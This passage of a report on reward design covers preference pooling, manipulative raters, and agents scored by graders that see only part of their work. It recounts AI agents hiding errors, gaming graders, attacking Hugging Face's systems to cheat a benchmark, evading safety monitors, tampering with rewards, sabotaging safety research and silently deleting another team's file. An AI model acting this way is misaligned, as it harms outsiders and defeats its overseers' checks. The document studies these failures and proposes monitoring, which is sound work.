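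The two papers are compatible. One shows how bad pooling can be when the comparisons are badly chosen, and the other shows that developers can prevent most of the damage by asking raters about answers the model actually gives. Both results concern only the average. Suppose everyone in the 90/10 example gets 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. Always giving the brief answer then yields an average of 0.9, the most that any single policy for everyone can achieve. Its distortion is 1, the best possible value, even though a tenth of the population gets nothing. Nash learning would also always give the brief answer. When pooling falls short of the best average, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that some people gain from the shortfall while others lose.

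### A guarantee for each group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's average utility with what it would get from the best single policy for that group. Their method, GLHF, learns a policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, so different people can get different answers. With enough comparisons, every group's distortion is at most the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the 90/10 example, everyone could get their preferred answer, for an average of 1 instead of 0.9.

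The guarantee requires designers to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to, in training and afterwards. Groups may overlap, and adding more of them requires little extra data. Small groups require more raters overall, because the error depends on how many raters come from each group. Covering a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population takes about ten times as many raters as covering one that makes up 10 per cent.

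Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They measured the results on people outside the training data. The six groups included one containing everyone and others based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and having children. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.28 with Nash learning, 1.25 with a version of GLHF that ignored the groups, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. Nash learning and the version of GLHF that ignored the groups both raised average utility above random choice but lowered it for several groups, a much milder form of the traffic agent's collapse.

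The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement, after looking at some of the data. Their main test also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and the theory's guarantees don't cover that case. The advantage was similar when they set η to 4. A second test, using ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. A language model supplied those ratings, so they are weaker evidence about people.

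Personalised answers do not help when the same decision must apply to everyone, such as which requests an assistant refuses because they endanger others. They also require information about the user, and Williams and colleagues' assistant used such information to identify people it could exploit.

### Reward hacking or majority rule?

Whether the 90/10 example is reward hacking depends on the true reward. A developer might argue that nothing has gone wrong, because most people wanted brief answers and got them. The table shows what happens in the example as optimisation becomes stronger, using three ways of combining the 100 people's expected utilities. The geometric mean ranks policies in the same order as the product rule.

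| β | Chance of the brief answer | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.00002 |

The proxy reward rises in every row. If designers care about the average, the true reward rises too, so there is no hacking. If they care about the worst-off person, the true reward falls from the start. If they use the geometric mean, the true reward rises until the policy matches the raters' 90/10 split, then falls, eventually below its starting level.

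Favoring the majority's answer raises the average benefit if both groups care about equally much, but lowers it if the 10 people would gain more than nine times as much from their preferred answer as each of the other 90 would from theirs. The raters would make the same choices in either case, so a developer cannot show from comparisons alone that the policy serves people well on average.

The appeal to majority rule is also not quite accurate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly uses a rule for making collective decisions, and that RLHF's rule resembles the Borda count, which can reject an answer that beats every other answer head to head. In the three-answer example, it rejected the favourite of 60 per cent of raters. A developer who wants majority rule should choose it openly, because the usual training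 does not reliably provide it. If the developer assumed that the raters basically agreed, nobody chose a rule, and the neglect of the minority is better described as a reward design mistake than as a majority decision.

### Raters who misreport

The discussion so far has assumed honest raters, but people with a stake in the policy may do better by lying. In the three-answer example, B is winning because everyone prefers it to C, and those who favour A can see this. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C falls. Once a little over a third of them do this, B's Borda score drops below A's 60 per cent and A wins. Nobody has to lie about their favourite answer, and each false choice looks like an ordinary difference in taste.

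*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. A weaker version allows a rater to gain from misreporting, but only up to a small fixed amount.

Such methods can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule picks one winner from three or more options, and any option can win, then either somebody can sometimes gain by lying or one person always decides. Designers can avoid this problem when the options lie along a line and everybody prefers options closer to their own ideal. Choosing the median of the reported ideals, unlike choosing the mean, is then strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying.

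Suppose three people want answers of 100 words and two want 200, and each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the answer's length and the length they want.

| Rule | Length chosen | Total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 140 words | 12,000 |
| Median | 100 words | 20,000 |
| Mean, one person claims to want 500 words | 200 words | 30,000 |

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it ignores the two people who want longer answers. Total dissatisfaction is two-thirds higher than with the mean of honest ratings. The median is still better than a mean that one person has manipulated, so the choice depends on how likely the raters are to lie. Paid raters usually have little reason to lie because they seldom care how the finished model behaves. Users, companies and political groups may care a great deal, like the parties that adapted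 their posts to Facebook's scoring.

Rules that protect the worst-off can be especially easy to exploit if groups report their own scores. In a federated system like Srewa and colleagues', the server has no access to a country's data and must rely on the scores the country sends. If the server uses the lowest score any country gives each response, a country could subtract the same large amount from all its scores so that they are always the lowest. The policy would then be trained on that country's preferences alone.

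## Software agents scored by a grader that sees only part of their work

Honest raters who agree with one another can still train an agent badly if they see only part of what it did. The simulated robot hand exploited this by hovering between the camera and the object, and the booking assistant did so by claiming success when the user could not see the error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person compares two runs of an agent from an incomplete record, forms a belief about what probably happened in each, and tends to choose the run that seems better under that belief. RLHF treats the choice as a judgement of the run itself, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks.

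### An agent that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent can install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can stop after the driver, or it can attempt CUDA with either ordinary logging, which records success or failure, or error messages suppressed, so that a failure leaves no trace. The user considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one.

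If a log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, which is worth −5. If an evaluator thinks these are equally likely, the log's expected value is −2.

| What happened | True reward | Reward as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
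| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, ordinary logging earns an average reward of 3.5, and the evaluator's estimate is also 3.5. Hiding errors earns only 3, but the evaluator estimates 4.5, so training favours it. The agent installs CUDA no more often than before. Its estimated reward is higher only because the evaluator mistakes some of its failures for a decision not to try.

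Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the evaluator overestimates its work by more, on average, than the truly best policy's work and also rates it higher. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In this example, ordinary logging scores higher only if the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the extra penalty for hiding an error were 5 points instead of 1, the evaluator would only need to be more than half sure.

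### An agent that pays to look good

A suspicious evaluator can also lead training to favour a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the driver and earn 1 point. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure values that policy at −4.4. An attempt with ordinary logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it accurately, so training favours the attempt. The agent therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking as if it had hidden a failure.

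In overjustification, the agent does worse work than it would under the best policy, but the evaluator underestimates that work by less. For example, an agent may be asked to install NumPy, a software package that installs silently when it succeeds. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves the installation worked but which the user would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, and a failure −1. If half of all attempts succeed, quiet installation is worth 2 on average and detailed logging 1.5. But an evaluator who thinks a silent log has only a 10 per cent chance of meaning success values quiet installation at −0.25, so the agent turns on logging and gives up half a point to prove that it did the work. If the evaluator is 90 per cent confident instead, a silent log looks worth 4.5, and the agent scores best by not installing NumPy at all,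 which also leaves a silent log.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always leave the same record, any policy that RLHF selects because it scores higher than the truly best policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Something close to overjustification has occurred in commercial training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how its model Mythos Preview gamed a reward intended to make it more honest by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

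If designers know what the evaluator believes, they can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The corrected method failed in the example where the agent hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparisons cannot show how the evaluator would value each case separately. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify than the simulated evaluator's. The model has only one evaluator, whose reward counts as the true one, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

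### The attack on Hugging Face

Many software agents are scored by an automatic grader instead of a person. A grader that runs unit tests checks only a program's output on those tests, so a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers will pass. Rogero reports that current agents often cheat in this way or tamper with the tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test scored how well a model could hack, and OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the usual safeguards (Fortune, 2026). iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

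OpenAI's agents were rewarded for solving a test's questions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face, an outside company, had a great deal at stake in what the agents did, but the score counted only solved questions and ignored any damage to the company. The agents focused on the questions they were least likely to solve honestly. Of the tasks they discussed on a shared message board, 93 per cent related to the hardest 22 per cent of the test.

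Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. Financiarul, a Romanian news site relaying a Fortune article from October, reports their finding that an agent unable to answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Suppose a solved question scores 1 and a failure 0, and let *q* be the chance that a cheat succeeds and goes unnoticed. The expected scores are then:

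admit failure: 0

cheat: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*

Cheating has the higher expected score even if it works only one time in a hundred. If the attack harms the outside company by as much as 50 solved questions are worth, the true reward for cheating is at most −49, but the two lines above stay the same.

If getting caught carries a penalty of *c*, the second line changes, and cheating is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) × *c*. Admitting failure is then the better choice if the penalty exceeds about 0.11 when *q* is 0.1, or 9 when *q* is 0.9. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a forum post, argues that developers therefore do not have to remove every loophole, but only catch and punish cheating often enough that an agent could not find any group of tasks on which cheating is reliably the better choice.

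But a penalty also makes concealment more valuable. If an agent can raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.6 by hiding its cheating, doing so adds 0.5 to its expected score without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it adds 1, taking the expected score from −0.8 to 0.2. A penalty is therefore safest when the agent can do little to affect its chance of detection. Anthropic appears to have considered this risk when it added a monitor to its own training later that summer, since it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A penalty for cheating protects outsiders only when the grader counts harming them as cheating.

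### What the agents were trying to do

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", as quoted by the security company ZeroPath. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Küsters gives an early account in which the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. By late August, Fortune was describing the intrusion as an effort to cover up earlier cheating. iTnews adds that the agents were trying to hide the cheating from a check that the scorer did not have.

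In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, three days before the attack began, the agents launched a wide range of projects on ways to cheat, according to METR (2026). This order suggests that the attack grew out of the cheating, but does not establish the attack's purpose. OpenAI discusses the incident as a case of reward hacking, which it calls a common problem in training and evaluations. It also says that persistence is valuable in an agent but can make misalignment worse.

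All of these accounts say the agents were pursuing a score, but they differ on whether the attack was meant to produce correct answers or to protect answers the agents had already obtained by cheating. Protecting those answers would be an attempt to raise *q* in the calculation above. Which account is right is uncertain, because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and incomplete records of the activity related to the attack. METR says the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to iTnews, the investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was lying.

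The newsletter EHO Musings quotes a statement that the internal version of the grader never checked whether an agent had used the proper solution, and that the agents' scores did not improve. If that is correct, the attack achieved nothing even by the agents' own standard. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In Lang and colleagues' example, the evaluator had to guess what the agent had done, but here the agents guessed wrongly what the grader could see. Adding a term for outsiders to the score would therefore help only if the agents expected the grader to apply it.

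### Training a model on known loopholes

An evaluation does not change the policy it measures, so if the agents were seeking reward, they had presumably learned to do so in earlier training. Anthropic tested whether loopholes in training could produce this kind of behaviour. In an experiment it described in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments, each consisting of a task and the software that scores it. Earlier models had cheated in some of these environments during real training, and reviewers had found loopholes in the rest.

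The researchers then tested the model in new simulations, some based on the Hugging Face incident. Another language model supplied the results of its actions, so nothing real was at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies. It would tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

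The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the training caused the change, but it does not show how many loopholes are needed to cause it. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged just over 10 per cent of its production environments in a review that spring, for faults including broken tasks and reward hacking. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It suspects that its remaining mistakes contributed to its own models' break-ins at outside organisations, but it does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

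According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model behaved no worse than the regular Opus model on requests that involved no hacking, tests or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This is reassuring for a person who asks the model an ordinary question. It is less reassuring for outsiders who may be affected when an agent works on a scored task, as Hugging Face was. The boundary also depends on whether the model thinks someone is grading it, and a user might give that impression by accident, for example by asking an agent to make a set of tests pass.

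Astral Codex Ten discusses several possible explanations. The model may regard cheating on a graded task as serving an acceptable purpose, and so not see itself as generally malicious. The writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes habits, such as a catchy writing style, from plans that take many steps. He suspects that habits carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use but that plans to obtain a score do not, because they are useful only where there is a score. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says an agent can hack automatic graders but can only flatter graders that apply a looser written standard. As the blog understands him, he thinks models correctly place people in the second group. No experiment supports one of these explanations and rules out the others.

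### Why an earlier experiment found wider harm

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* summarises much broader effects that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

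| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained model | An Opus-class model |
| Source of the loopholes | Hints told the model how to manipulate rewards | Environments already hacked in real training, or found hackable in review |
| Effect on graded tasks | Cheating | Cheating, including attacks on simulated outside systems |
| Effect elsewhere | Lying about its goals, sabotage of safety research | Little change, unless the model expected grading |

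A pretrained model has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. It may therefore have had little established character, so learning to cheat may have shaped its behavior in general. The hints may also have mattered, because they presented the loopholes as ways to manipulate its reward. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they cannot show which difference was responsible.

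After Anthropic gave the 2025 model further training with RLHF, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. The 2026 model showed a similar split. A developer who tested either model only through conversation would have missed the problem.

The 2025 experiment provides some evidence that how a model understands its cheating affects its wider behaviour. When the training instructions said that hacking was allowed, the model still hacked but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against hacking made the wider misbehaviour worse. One theory is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deceit and sabotage. Anthropic says it uses such instructions in training Claude as a precaution against hacks that it fails to notice. The permission does not protect anyone harmed by the hack itself, because the hack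 still earns the same score.

Other ways of conveying the same message have not worked as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026, title shortened) describes training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to have a good character, but it still learned to hack when they then trained it on hackable programming tasks.

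Cheating can also spread from tasks where it does little harm to tasks where it does a lot. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on examples of hacks that caused only minor harm. Its rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. When the training tasks had no oversight, the rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the results may overstate how far hacking would spread in practice. But they suggest that a loophole that harms nobody in training may still matter to the people the agent affects later.

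### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan began publishing hacking rates for leading models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The tracker covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

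| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. First place is also uncertain, because Gray Swan's press release (2026) gives rates from 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models that do not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

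Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A low rate may be partly due to a model recognising that it is being tested. Financiarul reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, mentioned being under evaluation in about 41 to 51 per cent of cases. The rates also come from ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do on an extremely hard security test with its safeguards reduced.

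An average over scenarios can hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheats 4 per cent of the time might cheat in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or it might always cheat in one scenario and never in the others. The second pattern would be much more dangerous for anyone that scenario affects. Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, so readers can look for such cases.

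In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. In one run, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that measured only free space would have given it full marks.

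## Detecting collapse by following each stakeholder's outcome

In the build-cache run, a count of other teams' files would have exposed the deletion. Designers can do the same for any agent that affects several parties. They measure each party's outcome separately and compare it with the outcome under the base policy. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the stakeholders, including any that the reward leaves out.
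2. For each one, choose a held-out measure of how they fare.
3. Run the base policy and record the level of each measure.
4. During training and after release, log every reward component and every outcome separately from the combined reward.
5. Set a floor for each outcome, which is the lowest level that is acceptable.
6. If the combined reward rises while any outcome falls below its floor, stop or investigate.

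In the last step, designers look for collapse. When the combined reward and the outcomes fall together, training is failing in an ordinary way, and the designers will notice without this step.

### Who belongs on the list

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people and organisations that a recommender system affects into six roles. The table shows these roles for one of the paper's examples, a job portal that suggests candidates to recruiters.

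| Role | Who has it | On the job portal | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People who receive recommendations | Recruiters | Time spent per candidate |
| Providers | People who supply the items | Job seekers | Salary increase |
| System | The organisation that runs the service | The portal | Share of candidates hired |
| Upstream | People who contribute through the providers | Training colleges | Grades |
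| Downstream | People affected by what consumers choose | Companies with vacancies | Time until a post is filled |
| Third parties | Others with an interest in the results | Government | Unemployment rate |

The job seekers are the items here, so a reward based on recruiters' clicks would leave out the people with the most at stake.

Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the organisation that runs the system. Its staff know whom it serves, and its lawyers know which regulators have an interest. Providers can then name the upstream parties, and consumers can name the downstream ones. Interviews with each group can stop when new participants raise no new goals.

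The six roles are only a start, because people in the same role can have opposite interests. In the merging experiment, drivers on the ramp and on the highway were all consumers of the same traffic controller. A designer who recorded one figure for all drivers would have missed the blocked ramp. Burke and colleagues recommend looking for subgroups within each role, especially ones that market research may have overlooked.

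### Choosing a measure

If an artist on a streaming service wants to build an audience, total plays are a poor measure of success, since they may all come from existing fans. Burke and colleagues suggest a hypothetical measure that counts the listeners outside the artist's audience who received a recommendation and played the whole song, then divides by the size of the existing audience. With 50 such listeners and 1,000 existing fans, the score is 0.05. But if the artist's audience doubles and the number of new listeners stays at 50, the score halves even though the artist is doing well. Logging both counts along with the ratio would avoid this false alarm.

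Burke and colleagues want the people concerned to check that a measure reflects their goals. This is unusual. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that designers normally decide what counts as a good recommendation and users take part mainly as test subjects.

A measure kept out of training can still share the reward's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from another language model acting as a judge. They deliberately gave the judge a flaw, such as giving extra points for self-praise. After training with that flaw, the model's score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who had held out only Arena-Hard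 would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same habits as the training judge.

Held-out tests of software have a similar weakness. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 145 programming problems and hid up to ten of each problem's tests. Nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human review found that five of these were hacks or shortcuts and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed the hidden tests too, because those tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

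Some outcomes take a long time to appear. In another of Burke and colleagues' examples, a system recommends course material to school students, who find out only at the end of term whether they have passed. Designers can use an earlier sign, such as weekly test marks, but this is another proxy and may fail in the same ways as the reward.

A long-running holdout deals with delay more directly. The platform keeps a random group of users on the old policy for months and compares them with everyone else. This also solves a problem with the third step of the procedure. A base level recorded in June may be out of date by December, but the holdout group and other users are compared over the same period. The method works less well for artists, who have listeners in both groups. Kuaishou dealt with this in its experiment by dividing creators as well as users.

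There may be no data on other parties. Burke and colleagues note that the usual datasets for recommender research contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers. Designers can interview the missing parties or collect complaints, but some outcomes will remain unmeasured. The log should list these parties as unmeasured, so that nobody mistakes the absence of an alarm for evidence that they are safe.

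### How an average hides a collapse

Suppose every user has an outcome of 0.70 under the base policy. A new policy raises 98 per cent of users to 0.72 and drops the other 2 per cent to 0.10. The mean is now

0.98 × 0.72 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.7076

Each person in the small group has lost 30 times as much as each other user has gained, but the other users outnumber them 49 to 1. With gains and losses of this size, the mean rises whenever the losing group makes up less than about 3.2 per cent of users.

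Other statistics can reveal the loss, depending on the group's size. The table's last column shows what happens if the losing group then leaves.

| Statistic | Base policy | New policy | After the group leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.7076 | 0.72 |
| 5th percentile | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average of the lowest 5% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1st percentile | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Losing group's average | 0.70 | 0.10 | No data |

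The 5th percentile is the level that 5 per cent of users fall below. It rises here because the losing group makes up less than 5 per cent of users. A low percentile detects the collapse only if the percentile is below the group's percentage share of users, which designers may not know. The average of the lowest 5 per cent is safer, because a group of 2 per cent still pulls it down by a third.

These statistics can also hide a loss because they do not track individuals. Suppose 2 per cent of users were at 0.10, and a new policy raises them to 0.70 while dropping a different 2 per cent from 0.70 to 0.10. Every percentile stays the same. Designers can detect the loss only if they follow the same people, or groups with fixed membership, from one policy to the next.

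When the losing group leaves, every statistic that still has data looks better than it did under the base policy. The same happens when a platform surveys only the creators who have stayed, or a traffic controller averages only completed journeys. Designers can prevent this by fixing the membership of each group at the start and counting departures. They also need a separate limit on the number of departures, because scoring the people who left as zero would still give a mean of 0.7056, which is above 0.70.

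### How many people to measure

If the losing group makes up 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 100 has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of including none of them, or about 13 per cent. Designers need 149 users to reduce that chance to 5 per cent and 228 to reduce it to 1 per cent. If the group makes up one user in a thousand, they need about 3,000 to reduce it to 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb for the 5 per cent level, the sample should be at least three divided by the group's share.

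That only makes it likely that the sample includes one member of the group, whose low score could be bad luck. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the number of people to measure under each policy:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and δ is the change designers want to detect. The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate they will accept, and is 1.96 for 5 per cent. The value of *z*₂ depends on how reliably they want to detect a real change, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent.

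If σ is 0.2, a handful of people from the losing group would be enough to reveal a fall of 0.60, but detecting a fall of 0.05 requires 252 members of the group under each policy. A random sample would need about 12,600 users under each policy to include that many, because only one in 50 users belongs to the group. Designers who know in advance who belongs to it can measure 252 members under each policy directly, which is a practical reason to name the groups at the start.

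### Setting the floors

Technology companies already use something close to floors in A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version of a product and others the old one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe Spotify's rules in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. A change should improve success metrics, while guardrail metrics must not fall by more than a set margin. In one example, time spent on music is the success metric and time spent on podcasts is a guardrail, so that music does not gain at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also checks whether any of these metrics, or others such as the share of users whose app crashes, get worse.

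A check for decline and a guardrail treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a group's outcome was 0.70 under the base policy and its floor is 0.65. Under the new policy, the designers estimate it at 0.68, give or take 0.05. The check for decline raises no alarm, because the true figure could still be 0.70. The guardrail blocks the change, because the true figure could also be 0.63, which is below the floor. For small groups, whose estimates are always uncertain, a check for decline tends to let a change through and a guardrail tends to block it. A guardrail therefore better protects a party that would suffer badly from a mistake.

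A guardrail on an average can still miss some stakeholders' losses. Time spent on podcasts could rise overall while a few podcasters lost their entire audience. The guardrail in Spotify's example protects a part of the business. To protect people, designers would have to apply the same test to each group's outcome.

The right floor depends partly on whose interests it is meant to protect. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that discards any item below a minimum predicted rating, then recommends the most profitable of the rest. With a minimum of 4.9 there are few profitable items to choose from, and with a minimum of 3.0 users reject many of the recommendations. Profit is highest at 4.5, so a floor set there serves the company, even though it looks like a protection for users, who might well prefer a higher one.

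The exact level matters less when an outcome collapses suddenly. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds for deciding when hacking had begun. In one training run, all 12 put the start between steps 91 and 95. In another, where the model was slowly learning to use a rewarded format, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443. A designer who expects a slow decline may want a warning level above the floor, because the policy may get worse for a long time before the outcome reaches the floor.

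### Too many alarms

Testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. Schultzberg calculates that eight independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, have about a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. For 50 groups, the chance is 92 per cent.

A worst-group score has the same problem. Suppose designers measure 20 people in each of 50 groups, every group's true average is 0.70, and the new policy has affected none of them. If individual outcomes vary as before, the lowest of the 50 measured averages will typically be about 0.60, so a floor of 0.65 would almost always raise a false alarm.

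The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 groups, each test is allowed a rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This keeps the overall rate below 5 per cent, but detecting a fall of 0.05 requires 547 people from each group instead of 252. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of users, a random sample would have to include about 27,000 users under each policy.

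Designers can also treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate and repeat the test on new users. An unaffected group has only a 0.25 per cent chance of failing both tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 groups falls from 92 per cent to about 12. But designers must also detect real harm twice, and if each test does so 80 per cent of the time, both will do so only 64 per cent of the time.

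According to Schultzberg, Spotify needs to correct for every metric when deciding whether to abort an experiment, because any one of them can trigger an abort. When deciding whether to release a change, it needs to correct only for the success metrics. For example, with two success metrics and ten guardrails, it divides the 5 per cent by 2 instead of 12.

The best justification for this is that a change that puts a party below its floor has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that party's test, however many other tests there are. Schultzberg also argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does not matter if a success metric has really improved, because releasing the change is then correct. That is true only if the improvement outweighs the harm, and a floor is meant to rule out such trades.

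Each added guardrail also makes it more likely that a harmless change will be blocked. If each of ten independent guardrails lets a harmless change through 80 per cent of the time, all ten do so only 11 per cent of the time. For all ten to let it through 80 per cent of the time, each would have to do so about 98 per cent of the time, which requires much more data. Some designers will be tempted to drop stakeholders from the list instead.

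### Groups that nobody named

Designers cannot list every group in advance. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) studied how experiments can detect harm to a group that nobody has identified. They simulated trials with 2,000 participants in which the treatment harmed a tenth of them and had no effect on the rest. At the halfway point, a standard test compared the average outcome of everyone who had received the treatment with that of everyone who had not. Even when the harm was one standard deviation, the test stopped fewer than 20 per cent of trials.

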